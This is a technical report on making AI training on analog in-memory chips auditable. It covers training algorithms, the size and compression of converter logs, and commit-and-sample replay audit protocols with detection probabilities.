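The simplest fully in-memory method is analog stochastic gradient descent, or analog SGD. The chip sends pulses along the rows to represent the inputs and along the columns to represent the errors. Larger values get more pulses, at random times, and a device changes only when pulses arrive on its row and column together. If a row has pulses in five of ten time slots and a column has pulses in four, the device where they cross gets two coinciding pulses on average. The average number of coincidences is proportional to the input times the error, which is the gradient. The chip updates the whole array at once.

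Some of the randomness in this process is digital. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States via Multi-tile Residual Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that random pulses give the right update on average, with a variance proportional to the learning rate and the size of one weight step. If a seeded generator creates the pulses, an auditor can reproduce them exactly.

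The response of each device is analog, and the auditor can't reproduce it. Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, write the actual update as:

w ← w − ηΔw·F(w) − η|Δw|·G(w)

Here Δw is the gradient and η is the learning rate. F is the average of the responses to upward and downward pulses, and G is half their difference. An ideal device would have F = 1 and G = 0. In real devices, both depend on the current weight and vary from device to device.

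In the model used in *Fast Offset Corrected In-Memory Training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2023), a device's weight can quickly differ from what the net pulse count suggests. Suppose a device has weights from −1 to 1 and about 20 levels, so that a pulse at zero changes the weight by 0.1. At weight w, an upward pulse raises the weight by 0.1 × (1 − w) and a downward pulse lowers it by 0.1 × (1 + w). Starting from 0.5, one upward pulse gives 0.55, and one downward pulse then gives 0.395. The net pulse count is zero, but the weight has fallen by about a fifth. The simulations also add random variation of 30 percent to each pulse, which a log of pulses could not capture.

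Repeated pairs of upward and downward pulses pull each device toward its symmetry point, the weight at which the two responses are equal. This pull interferes with learning, and Gokmen and Haensch developed an algorithm called Tiki-Taka to counter it. Tiki-Taka uses one array, A, to collect gradients and another, W, to store most or all of each weight. The second version, TTv2, adds a digital matrix, H, to filter out noise:

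1. W computes the forward and backward products.
2. The chip applies the gradient to A with random pulses, as in analog SGD.
3. After a set number of updates, the chip reads one row of A by applying an input to that row only.
4. Digital logic scales the reading and adds it to the same row of H.
5. Wherever a value in H passes 1 or −1, the chip sends a single pulse to that weight in W and resets the value in H to zero.

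The auditor can use the logged readings of A to recompute H and every pulse sent to W, and can also recompute the random pulses sent to A. But the conductances of both arrays remain unknown, and the auditor has to take the collected gradients from the logged readings rather than calculate them.

The next version, AGAD (analog gradient accumulation with dynamic reference), deals with errors in the zero point of A. It regularly flips the sign of the inputs before they reach A, then flips the readings back. If the true signal is g and the zero point is off by o, the chip first reads g + o. With the inputs flipped, it reads −g + o, which becomes g − o when flipped back, and the two add up to 2g. AGAD also keeps a digital running average of the readings and uses it as the zero point, instead of storing a reference in a separate analog array. An auditor can replay the signs, averages and references,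 so more of AGAD's state is replayable than TTv2's.

Lee, Solomon and colleagues (2026) report the first hardware demonstration of AGAD in *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array*. It is still far from training a useful network. A and W were 2 × 2 arrays of resistive memory, whose devices had only 8.8 distinguishable levels on average and symmetry points that moved from one measurement to the next. The chip learned a target weight of −0.5 along one diagonal, with a mean squared error of 0.005, or a typical error of about 0.07.

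These methods are attractive because they leave little digital work, but an auditor can no longer recompute the work they move into the array. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training and Inference* (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the digital work of updating an n × n matrix grows with n² in mixed-precision training but only with n in analog SGD and Tiki-Taka. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that AGAD has about 50 times lower latency than mixed precision.

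### Weights that exist only as analog states

When the array holds the only copy of the weights, a checkpoint can't include an exact copy of them. An auditor can still replay from it, because the proof requires only the digital state. But the auditor can't load the same weights onto another chip, and can't tell from the replay which model the trainer ended up with.

Periodic readout helps with both problems by giving an estimate of the weights at chosen points. In mixed-precision and in-memory training, it shows how the pulses actually changed the weights, so errors in the auditor's estimate don't build up indefinitely.

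The readout is noisy because it uses the same circuits as training. The obvious method is to apply an input to one row at a time and read that row's weights from the outputs. Gokmen simulated this for a 512 × 512 tile with 9-bit converters and noise of about 10 percent of the maximum weight. A single pass of 512 reads gave very poor estimates, which improved with 20 passes, or 10,240 reads.

Random inputs on all the rows at once worked much better for the same number of reads. If the columns of X are the inputs and the columns of Y are the outputs, linear regression estimates the weights as:

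W_est = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

The standard error was 0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1. A rough calculation explains the improvement. Reading each of the 512 rows 20 times takes 10,240 reads, and averaging the 20 reads of a row reduces independent noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. With random inputs between −1 and 1, every read carries information about all 512 rows, so the same number of reads reduces the noise by a factor of about 57.

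With an error of 0.002, the effect of a single pulse is visible on a device with 20 levels, where each pulse changes the weight by about 0.1. On a device with 1,200 levels, one pulse changes the weight by only about 0.0017, which is too small to distinguish from the error. Halving the error takes four times as many reads.

Averaging also can't remove errors that are the same in every read, such as those caused by a converter with the wrong gain. Nandakumar and colleagues note that drift and fluctuations make each multiplication use slightly different weights, even if no pulse has arrived in between. An averaged estimate therefore describes the weights over a period rather than at one instant.

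Gokmen uses this by spreading the reads over training. In a simulation of the last ten epochs (passes through the data), 100,000 extra reads estimated the average weights with an uncertainty below 0.1 percent. The reads added about 0.1 percent to the analog tiles' work. The averaged model was more accurate than the one on the chip.

This method also lets an auditor recompute the extracted model bit for bit, because the random inputs come from a seed, the outputs are converter codes in the log, and the regression is digital. The weights in the array still remain uncertain. If the trainer deploys the extracted model on digital hardware, the replay reproduces the model that people use.

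### Equilibrium propagation and other analog loops

The designs so far convert values to digital form after each layer. Equilibrium propagation can do far more between conversions. It uses circuits whose voltages settle into a state that minimizes a quantity called the energy, which depends on the input and the weights. Training takes two phases:

1. In the free phase, the circuit receives an input and settles. Call the values at two connected nodes sᵢ and sⱼ.
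2. In the nudged phase, a small push of strength β moves the outputs toward the target, and the circuit settles again at s′ᵢ and s′ⱼ.

In a common type of network, with learning rate α, the update for the weight between the two nodes is:

Δθᵢⱼ = (α/β)(s′ᵢs′ⱼ − sᵢsⱼ)

If a digital processor computes this update, the log must include the values of all the nodes in both phases. The auditor can then replay the update exactly, but not how the circuit settled. If each device instead adjusts itself using its local voltages, the chip may digitize only the outputs. In that case, the auditor can check little more than the inputs, the loss and the push.

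The update also involves dividing a small difference by β, which magnifies errors in the readings. If β is 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the product s′ᵢs′ⱼ changes the update by 0.1 times the learning rate.

Nest and Ernoult combine equilibrium propagation with backpropagation in a network that alternates between digital and analog blocks. In the forward pass, each digital block passes its output to an analog block, which settles and passes its state to the next digital block. In the backward pass, the digital side computes an error and uses it to nudge the analog block in one direction and then the other. The differences between the two settled states give the gradients and the error for the preceding block.

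Each analog block therefore settles three times per example, and a log would need to record its state each time. An auditor could then use those states to replay the digital blocks and recompute all the gradients. The researchers trained a 16-layer network this way and got 46 percent accuracy on ImageNet32, a set of small images, but they simulated the analog blocks on digital hardware.

General-purpose analog computers can have even fewer conversions. They solve differential equations with loops of integrators, circuits that add up a signal over time. Ulmann and colleagues describe a halt mode that pauses the integrators so the user can read their values. A log of those readings could be used to replay any digital work that follows, but not the analog computation between halts.

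### The five designs compared

The last column of the table counts the forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient as a third of the matrix work each.

| Design | What the log supplies | What the auditor can replay | What the auditor can't replay | Matrix work recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital weights, analog multiplier | Forward and backward products | Gradients, optimizer and exact weights | The products | One third |
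| Hardware in the loop | Outputs of the forward pass | Loss, backward pass and updates, with exact weights if software keeps them | The forward pass | Two thirds |
| Mixed precision | Forward and backward products, plus any weight readings | Gradients, accumulator and every pulse | The products and the resulting weights | One third |
| In-memory pulses (analog SGD, Tiki-Taka, AGAD) | Forward and backward products, plus readings of the gradient array where there is one | Pulses, digital filters and any extracted digital model | The products, the collected gradients and the resulting weights | Almost none |
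| Equilibrium propagation and other analog loops | Settled or halted values | Digital blocks, and updates if a digital processor computes them | The settling and any updates made inside the circuit | From almost none to the gradient and all digital blocks |

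## How much data does the log contain?

With one byte per reading, a converter log takes about F/(3R) bytes, where F is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run and R is the number of input rows in a tile. For tiles with 512 rows, that is about 78 petabytes for a model with a billion weights and several zettabytes for a frontier model. Nearly all of this is converter readings, because settings, seeds and calibration constants change much less often.

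### Counting the readings

A weight matrix with m outputs and n inputs takes ⌈n/R⌉ × ⌈m/C⌉ tiles, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

In the forward pass, the inputs enter on the rows, and each tile takes at most R of them, so each output is a sum of ⌈n/R⌉ partial results from different tiles. Each partial result goes through an ADC separately, and digital logic adds them afterward (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026, *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*). The forward pass therefore needs m⌈n/R⌉ readings per token. In the backward pass, the errors enter on the columns and the results come out on the rows, which takes n⌈m/C⌉ readings per token.

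For large matrices, rounding up makes little difference, and the total is about mn(1/R + 1/C). A single tile shows why. It holds RC weights, and for each token it produces C codes in the forward pass and R codes in the backward pass. If the tiles are square, so that R = C, the total is 2mn/R. Adding this up over all the matrices and all the training tokens gives:

readings ≈ 2PD/R

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Training is usually estimated to take F = 6PD operations, because the forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient each take one multiplication and one addition per weight per token. Substituting this estimate gives F/(3R) readings. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, P counts only those weights.

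The examples below use square tiles with R = 512 and 8-bit codes unless otherwise noted. Lammie, Vasilopoulos and colleagues assume the same tile size and resolution in *Improving the Accuracy of Analog-Based In-Memory Computing Accelerators Post-Training* (2024).

| Training run | Operations | Log | 40 TB disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' largest simulated run (123.6 million weights, 2.4 billion tokens) | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 PB | 29 |
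| One billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 78 PB | 2,000 |
| A run the size of Open-1B (1.61 billion weights, 400 billion tokens) | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 2.5 EB | 63,000 |
| A frontier-scale run | 10²⁵ | 6.5 ZB | 163 million |

### Comparison with checkpoints and disk supply

The log is much larger than the checkpoints a trainer already saves. A checkpoint takes about 16 bytes per weight if it stores four 32-bit numbers for each one: the weight, AdamW's two running averages and an accumulator for pending pulses. For a billion weights, that is 16 GB. A single training step on a million tokens adds about 3.9 TB to the log, as much as 244 checkpoints.

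This gap doesn't depend on model size. A batch of B tokens produces 2PB/R bytes of codes, which equals the 16P bytes of a checkpoint when B = 8R. With 512-row tiles, the log is larger than a checkpoint after 4,096 tokens.

The 40 TB disks in the table are a new Western Digital product described in 鲍's *西部数据电话会*, a report on the company's October 2026 earnings call. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte, the disks would cost about $1.6 million for the billion-weight run and about $130 billion for the frontier run. Solid-state drives (SSDs) would cost around 20 times as much, based on the price ratio in 虎嗅网's *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026).

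Western Digital had revenue of $4.38 billion in its latest quarter and about 42 percent of disk revenue in 2025. At the same price, these figures imply that the industry ships roughly 2 ZB per year, so a single frontier log would use about three years of the world's disk production.

Disks are also scarce. 虎嗅网 estimates that the supply of data-center disks will fall about 300 EB short of demand in 2026, and the frontier log is about 22 times that shortfall. 鲍 reports that Western Digital's average price per terabyte was 28 percent higher than a year earlier. *AI infrastructure fuels rising cloud storage demand across data centres* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that customers are already trying to secure Seagate disks for 2029.

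A trainer could plausibly buy enough disks for a complete log of a small research run, but not for a frontier run.

### What changes the estimate

The formula assumes that the analog core computes only the products that involve weights. Attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens, also multiplies matrices, but both matrices depend on the input, so a tile can't keep either fixed. Karfakis and Gupta note that these products run digitally for this reason, and Wu and colleagues also compute them digitally.

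Computing attention in the analog core could double the log. For each layer and token, a model with width d, h attention heads and a context of T tokens would need up to this many extra readings:

2hT + 4dT/R

The first term counts two products that compare a token with every other token, once for each head. The second counts four products that add up values over all T tokens, so they span T/R tiles. In a model with width 2,048, 16 heads and a context of 4,096 tokens, the extra readings total 196,608. The 12d² weights in a standard layer produce the same number, so the extra readings double the log. If the chip skips the later tokens that a language model isn't allowed to see, the log grows by about half instead.

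The formula also assumes that no ADC reads the weight gradients. This holds for most designs, but Tiki-Taka sometimes reads a row of its gradient array. If each token causes an update and the chip reads one row per tile after every ten updates, the log grows by 5 percent. Hardware-in-the-loop training has no backward readings, so its log is half as large.

Bit-slicing can make the log far larger. *Approximate ADCs for In-Memory Computing* (Ghosh, Sadana and colleagues, 2024) describes designs that store each bit of a weight in a different array, feed in the inputs one bit at a time, and then shift and add the results digitally. With 8-bit weights and inputs, each product takes 8 × 8 = 64 readings instead of one. These designs also tend to use small arrays, because larger arrays need ADCs with more bits. Even for one-bit operations, a 64 × 64 array needs a 6- to 8-bit ADC.

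However, slicing the inputs doesn't always add readings. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a flash-memory chip from IBM and Micron that also slices its inputs. Each ADC repeatedly fills a small capacitor and counts the fills. For less significant slices, the chip can increment a lower bit of the same counter, so the ADC outputs a single total at the end.

That chip needs two codes for each output because each column of weights uses two physical lines, and digital logic subtracts one reading from the other. The trainer can log only the difference to save space, but then the auditor can't check the subtraction.

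Retries after clipping also add data to the log. In Wu and colleagues' design, if any output exceeds the ADC's range, the chip halves the inputs and repeats the multiplication until nothing clips. If a quarter of multiplications need one retry, a log of every reading grows by a quarter. The trainer could instead record only the number of retries and the output codes from the final attempt. The auditor could then reproduce the rest of the computation, but could not confirm that each retry was necessary.

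Trainers often save memory by discarding activations after the forward pass and computing them again during the backward pass. On an analog chip, the second computation gives different codes, so the log must include both sets, which makes it 50 percent larger. The trainer can avoid this by reusing the first set.

Matrices also don't always fill their tiles. Lammie and colleagues mapped the language model RoBERTa onto 486 tiles. Many of its matrices are 768 × 768, and each needs four 512 × 512 tiles. Training such a matrix would take 3,072 readings per token, a third more than the 2,304 that 2mn/R gives. Across all twelve layers, the excess is about 22 percent.

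### How fast one chip produces data

A forward reading covers R multiplications and about R additions, or about 2R operations. A chip that performs S analog operations per second produces S/(2R) codes per second. This differs from F/(3R) because F also counts gradient operations, which produce no readings. For example, a chip with 256-row tiles that performs 60 trillion operations per second produces about 117 billion codes per second, or 117 GB/s at one byte each.

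The HERMES chip is close to this example. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) reports 64 tiles of 256 × 256 weights and a peak speed of 63.1 trillion operations per second. In the chip's fastest mode, every tile produces 256 readings in 133 nanoseconds, so the whole chip produces 123 billion readings per second, which matches the formula.

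Each ADC outputs two 12-bit counts per reading, one for positive current and one for negative, so a reading takes three bytes. The chip therefore produces about 370 GB/s of raw data, three times the rate at one byte per reading. The chip's accuracy tests used a slower, more accurate mode, in which a multiplication takes 520 nanoseconds and the raw rate is about 95 GB/s.

These are peak rates. When the chip generated image captions, one step of the main layer took 1.43 microseconds on 32 tiles in the accurate mode, including the digital work. That corresponds to about 17 GB/s of raw counts.

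The trainer would have to move this data somewhere, and current connections are slow in comparison:

- An 800-gigabit network link carries 100 GB/s, less than the 117 GB/s from the example chip.
- An SSD with four PCIe 5.0 lanes can receive at most about 16 GB/s, so the example chip would need at least eight.
- A stack of HBM3, a type of memory used beside AI processors, transfers about 819 GB/s. It could keep up with the chip, but logging would take up part of the bandwidth that training needs.

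At 117 GB/s, the example chip would fill a 40 TB disk in less than six minutes. The frontier run would produce 6.5 ZB over 90 days, or about 840 TB/s across the data center.

The connections inside a chip can also be too slow to export raw codes. On HERMES, a link between tiles carries at most 3.2 gigabits per second, while a tile in the accurate mode produces about 12 gigabits of raw counts per second. The link is fast enough for normal use because each tile normally converts its results to 8-bit outputs before sending them. A chip that exports raw codes would need wider connections, which use more area and energy.

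Slower chips with larger tiles produce less data to record. Narayanan and colleagues compare their chip with several others, including a 2022 flash chip with 1,024 × 1,024 tiles that performs 16.6 trillion operations per second. By the formula, the flash chip produces only about 8 GB/s at one byte per output. Their own chip performs 2.92 trillion operations per second with 512 input rows per tile, which gives about 2.9 GB/s, or twice that if the trainer logs both codes for each output. All of these chips are for inference, so these rates are estimates of what ADCs can produce, not measurements from a training chip.

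### Logging after the partial sums

The trainer can save a lot of space by logging each output after digital logic has added the results from different tiles. If an output is the sum of k partial results of b bits each, logging them separately takes kb bits. Logging only the sum takes about b + log₂k bits if the tiles share a scale. With 4,096 inputs and 512-row tiles, k is 8, so eight 8-bit codes become one 11-bit number.

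The savings increase with the model's width. Twenty standard layers with a width of 2,048 contain about a billion weights, and logging the sums reduces their log by a factor of about 4.6, from 78 to 17 PB. At a width of 16,384, which is more typical of a frontier model, the factor is about 29. The 6.5 ZB log would shrink to around 230 EB, still about a tenth of the disk industry's estimated yearly shipments.

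On the HERMES chip, Le Gallo and colleagues divided one layer of an image classifier, with 2,016 inputs and 224 outputs, among eight tiles. The raw counts for one input vector take 224 outputs × 8 tiles × 3 bytes = 5,376 bytes. The tiles add their results on the chip and produce 224 final outputs of one byte each, so a log of those outputs would be 24 times smaller.

The disadvantage is that the replay no longer covers the additions. If an adder is faulty or someone has changed it, the auditor sees only the wrong total and uses it. The same applies to any scaling or rounding before the logging point. On HERMES, that includes correcting each ADC's gain and offset, and converting results to 8-bit numbers when one tile passes them to another.

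Logging the sums also makes it harder to locate a problem, because a suspicious total could come from any of eight tiles, whereas separate codes would show which tile produced the unusual value. But the auditor no longer needs to reproduce the rounding of these additions exactly. That helps with designs such as the one in Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues (2022), *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware*, which adds the tiles' results in floating point because each tile has its own scale.

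### The effect of tile size

Doubling the tile size halves the number of readings, so the auditor has half as many intermediate values to examine. The analog core's share of the arithmetic stays about the same, but each reading covers twice as many operations that the auditor can't recompute separately. A forward reading covers about 1,024 operations at R = 512 and about 2,048 at R = 1,024.

Larger tiles also need more precise ADCs. Basumallik and colleagues calculate how many bits an ADC needs to capture a tile's output without losing any information:

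bits ≈ (weight bits) + (input bits) + log₂R − 1

With 8-bit weights and inputs, an ADC needs about 22 bits to digitize a sum over 128 rows without error, and about 24 bits for 512 rows. ADCs that precise use too much energy, so designers choose fewer bits and accept some error.

*Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling for Deep Learning Inference* (Rekhi, Zimmer and colleagues, 2019) shows how that error depends on the tile size R. It gives each reading an error variance of LSB²/12, the same as for ordinary rounding. The range of possible outputs is proportional to R, so with a fixed number of bits the LSB is too, and the error variance of each reading grows with R². The number of readings needed for a full output is proportional to 1/R, so the output's total error variance is proportional to R.

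Going from 128 to 512 rows therefore quadruples the variance and doubles the typical error. One extra bit halves the LSB and cancels this out. The trainer gets a quarter as many readings, but each has 9 bits instead of 8, so the log shrinks by a factor of 3.6 rather than 4.

In this model, the larger tile uses no more conversion energy. For high-resolution ADCs, one extra bit takes about four times as much energy per reading, but each reading covers four times as many multiplications. A designer could therefore choose larger tiles to reduce the log without losing energy efficiency or accuracy. In real arrays, however, Ghosh and colleagues point out that wire resistance and differences between devices make larger arrays less accurate, which is one reason designers divide matrices among smaller ones.

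### How far compression can go

Compression works by using short descriptions for likely values and longer ones for unlikely values. The minimum average length for lossless compression is called the entropy. If the codes follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of s LSB, their entropy is approximately:

½ log₂(2πes²) = log₂(4.13s) bits

Compressing the codes directly saves little. If the standard deviation s is 32 codes, an ADC with 256 codes covers four standard deviations on either side of zero. The entropy is then 7.0 bits per code, one bit less than the uncompressed size.

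The trainer could make the log smaller by predicting each reading and logging only the difference. It would compute the prediction digitally, multiplying the input by an estimate of the weights. A better estimate leaves smaller differences, but the noise would remain even with a perfect one. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ LSB, any lossless method needs at least about log₂(4.13σ) bits per reading on average.

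| What the trainer compresses | Standard deviation | Bits per reading | Log for the billion-weight run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 8 | 78 PB |
| The codes themselves | 32 LSB | 7.0 | 69 PB |
| Differences from a prediction using the intended weights | 5.2 LSB | 4.4 | 43 PB |
| Differences from a perfect prediction | 1 LSB | 2.1 | 21 PB |

The 5.2 LSB in the third row comes from Narayanan and colleagues' chip, whose outputs differed from the desired values by 4.1 percent of the maximum, assuming 256 codes cover the range from the negative to the positive maximum. A better estimate would include the wrongly programmed weights, which can cause much of this error.

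To measure how much such an estimate could help, Le Gallo and colleagues estimated the weights in each HERMES tile from its outputs for 2,048 random inputs, much as Gokmen did in simulation. When they stored each weight in one device, errors in the weights explained most of the total error, and the remainder was small. During training, however, the weights keep changing, so the trainer would have to keep updating the estimate.

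The formula slightly underestimates the average when the noise is small. At half an LSB of noise, it gives 1.05 bits, while the true average is about 1.25. At a tenth of an LSB, the true average is about a quarter of a bit, because most readings then match a perfect prediction. But even a perfectly compressed log would need fairly low noise to use less than the digital rounding log's 1.6 bits per entry.

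Compression also combines well with logging the partial sums. If eight tiles each have independent noise of 1 LSB, the noise in their sum is √8, or about 2.8 LSB. With a perfect prediction, the sum takes about 3.6 bits to log, compared with about 17 bits for the eight separate readings.

The main problem with prediction is that the trainer would have to calculate the forward and backward products digitally, which is the work the analog chip was meant to avoid. The auditor would have to reproduce the same predictions bit for bit to recover the codes. Compressing the log after training wouldn't reduce the number of multiplications.

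A prediction that takes less compute would save fewer bits. As long as the prediction error is much larger than the noise, halving the error saves only one bit per reading. A rough calculation with low-precision weights might save a few bits, but it still needs a multiplication for every weight and token.

A simpler option is for the trainer to drop the lowest bit of every code before the code reaches the digital logic, so that training and replay use the same rounded values. With noise of 1 LSB, this would raise the combined standard deviation of noise and rounding by about 11 percent and shrink an uncompressed 8-bit log by an eighth.

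It isn't clear how coarse a trainer could make the ADCs. A 4-bit log would be half the size of an 8-bit one. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations of inference, which transformed the weights to reduce errors, going down to 4-bit ADCs lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points for image models and 3.0 for language models. But errors can build up during training, and Wu and colleagues, who used 9-bit ADCs, leave training with much coarser ones to future work.

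## How can the log be committed to, and why must the data still be kept?

A trainer can commit to a converter log of any size by publishing a few short hashes. The auditor can then pick random segments and ask to see only those, which greatly reduces how much data the trainer must send and reveal. But the trainer must still store the log, because nobody can reproduce a noisy reading once it is deleted.

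### Commit first, challenge later

The protocol below adapts methods from digital audits to a converter log. The figures are for the billion-weight run from the previous section, assuming a million tokens per step. That makes 20,000 steps with 3.9 TB of codes each.

1. Before training, the trainer and auditor agree on the program, the data, the spacing of checkpoints, the number of samples and the source of random numbers.
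2. During each step, the trainer divides the codes into blocks of, say, 1 MB. It hashes each block together with its labels (step, tile and pass) and a secret random number, called a salt.
3. At the end of the step, the trainer builds a Merkle tree from the 3.9 million block hashes.
4. The trainer hashes the root of the tree together with a hash of the new training state and the hash published for the previous step, then publishes the result. This links the steps in a chain, so changing one step would change every later hash.
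5. A random number that nobody could have predicted at the time of publication determines which segments the auditor checks.
6. The trainer opens those segments by handing over the starting checkpoint, the training data, the codes and the salts.
7. The auditor confirms that the codes match the published hashes, replays the segment and compares the final state with the committed one.

The trainer publishes 32 bytes per step, or 640 KB for the whole 78 PB log.

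The protocol depends on the order of steps 4 and 5. A trainer who knew the random number in advance could limit its cheating to segments that the auditor wouldn't check. The trainer also mustn't be able to publish two versions of a hash and pick one later, or choose which random number counts. One solution is to agree in advance on a public beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. Several organizations jointly run the beacon drand, for example, so no single one controls the numbers.

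The block size is a compromise between the number of hashes and the amount an auditor must recompute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) discusses the same choice for a data center's network traffic. Hashing every packet would produce a huge number of hashes, while a single hash per month would force the auditor to recompute a whole month. With 1 MB blocks, the hashes of a converter log take up 0.003 percent as much space as the codes.

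The auditor needs all 3.9 TB of a step's codes to check even one weight, however small the blocks are. This is because each weight update adds up gradients from every token in the batch. Sending the codes for one step takes 39 seconds at 100 GB/s, so sending a segment of 100 steps takes more than an hour. Short segments are therefore better. They require more checkpoints, but a checkpoint for this model takes 16 GB, so saving one after every step would add only 0.4 percent to the log.

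### ReplayAudit, a digital example

Xia and colleagues built an audit of this kind for fine-tuning, in which a client pays a provider to adapt an existing model. The provider uses LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices, so a checkpoint takes only tens of megabytes. The audit has five phases:

1. **Pre-commit.** The client and provider fix the base model, settings and dataset, and the provider saves the initial state.
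2. **Train and commit.** For every step, the provider writes a record with hashes of the batch and of the training state before and after. The record also gives the reported loss and the size of the weight update. The provider hashes each record with a salt, links it to the previous one and saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
3. **Seal.** After the last step, the provider publishes the end of the chain, a Merkle root covering all the steps and a hash of the final weights.
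4. **Challenge.** The auditor combines the next beacon value with the sealed chain to choose which steps to check.
5. **Recompute and verify.** For each chosen step, the provider opens the nearest earlier checkpoint and all the records and batches from there on. The auditor replays the steps and compares the results. If anything is missing, the provider fails.

The researchers tested a prototype on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five. The prototype drew its random numbers locally after the seal instead of using a public beacon. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor's program drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected step 35. The provider had reported an update size of zero for that step, but the replay gave 0.085. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught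 the other two.

The audit took a fairly long time for such a small sample, 145 seconds compared with 363 seconds for training. The program replayed 34 steps to check eight, because it had to start from a checkpoint each time and sometimes also confirmed the loss of the preceding step.

Checkpoint spacing affects how much data an audit must open. In the researchers' model of an audit with ten samples from 200 steps, a checkpoint after every step adds 4.8 percent to training time, and the auditor replays ten steps. With a checkpoint every five steps, the overhead falls to 1.0 percent, but the auditor replays about 28 steps. For the billion-weight analog run, replaying 28 steps instead of ten would mean opening about 109 TB of codes instead of 39 TB.

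### How many segments to check

If k of N steps are bad and the auditor checks s steps at random, the chance of choosing at least one bad step is:

P = 1 − (N − k choose s) / (N choose s)

The fraction is the number of ways to choose s good steps, divided by the number of ways to choose any s steps. Xia and colleagues give these results for 200 steps and ten samples:

| Bad steps | Chance of choosing at least one | Samples needed for a 90 percent chance |
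|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 41 |

The auditor also replays the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step, so the actual chance of catching the provider can be higher. In one case with five skipped updates and checkpoints every five steps, ten random samples would cover at least one skipped update 55 percent of the time.

Even a low chance of detection can deter cheating if the penalty is large. If the chance of detection is P, a trainer who cares only about the average outcome has no reason to cheat when the penalty is more than (1 − P)/P times the gain. That threshold is 19 times the gain for a 5 percent chance of detection and 1.45 times for 40.85 percent.

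The auditor can also look for suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues ranked the steps by how unusual their loss changes and update sizes were, then took about 80 percent of the samples from the top 15 percent of the ranking. They compared this with uniform sampling on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, choosing the number of samples that gave a 90 percent chance of hitting a bad step:

| Type of cheating | Uniform samples | Guided samples | Change in audit time |
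|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled in 5 of 100 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled in 10 of 100 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped in 5 of 100 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The guided method did worse on skipped updates because none of them ranked in the top 15 percent, so most of the samples went to the wrong steps. The savings are also optimistic, since the researchers set the number of samples knowing which steps were bad, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A provider could also report smoother numbers to keep bad steps out of the top group. An auditor should probably take a good share of the samples uniformly.

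For long runs, it is easier to use the fraction of bad records, p. The chance that n random checks find at least one bad record is about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The detection rates below come from Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a draft design for checking AI computing between rival states. The last two columns apply these rates to the billion-weight analog run, where each sample is one step.

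| Samples | Chance of detection if 1% are bad | Chance of detection if 0.1% are bad | Share of the analog run | Codes to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 390 TB |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 1.5% | 1.2 PB |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 5% | 3.9 PB |
| 3,000 | ~100% | 95.0% | 15% | 12 PB |

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the total number of records. A large inference provider handles billions of requests, so 3,000 checks are a tiny fraction of the total. Training has far fewer and larger steps, so checking takes a larger share of the work. In the analog run, 0.1 percent is only 20 steps, and finding at least one of them with 95 percent confidence requires checking about 15 percent of the run. If the trainer cheated in a single step, the same 3,000 samples would have only a 15 percent chance of including it.

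### Why an analog trainer can't delete the log

A digital trainer can commit to far more data than it keeps. It can hash the activations and gradients and then delete them, because replaying from a checkpoint reproduces them. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a digital version of the billion-weight run would need to store about 3.2 TB, plus the training data and software. The analog trainer's log is about 24,000 times larger.

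An analog trainer can't regenerate the codes in this way. If it loaded the same weights and inputs onto the same chip, the noise would differ and the new codes wouldn't match the hash. Cankaya's overview states that the prover must be able to either reproduce committed network data or retrieve it from storage. An analog trainer therefore has to store its converter codes.

Deleting the codes and later recovering them by trying likely combinations until one matches the hash saves almost no space. Suppose the trainer can predict every reading perfectly apart from noise of 1 LSB, which leaves about 2.1 bits of uncertainty per code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialized chip could try at most 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, or about 2⁶⁹, which is enough to recover about 33 codes. Storing those codes directly would take 33 bytes, only one more than the hash.

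The auditor also can't excuse missing data, or a dishonest trainer could delete the segments it didn't want anyone to see. Both ReplayAudit and Cankaya's overview treat a missing record as a failed audit. This is harder on an analog trainer, which can't recompute records lost to disk failures from an earlier checkpoint as a digital trainer could. The log for the billion-weight run fills about 2,000 disks. If 1 percent of them failed in a year, the trainer would lose about 800 TB, or the codes for roughly 200 steps, so it needs backups. Adding two extra disks to every group of ten, for example, can protect against any two failures in a group and takes 20 percent more storage.

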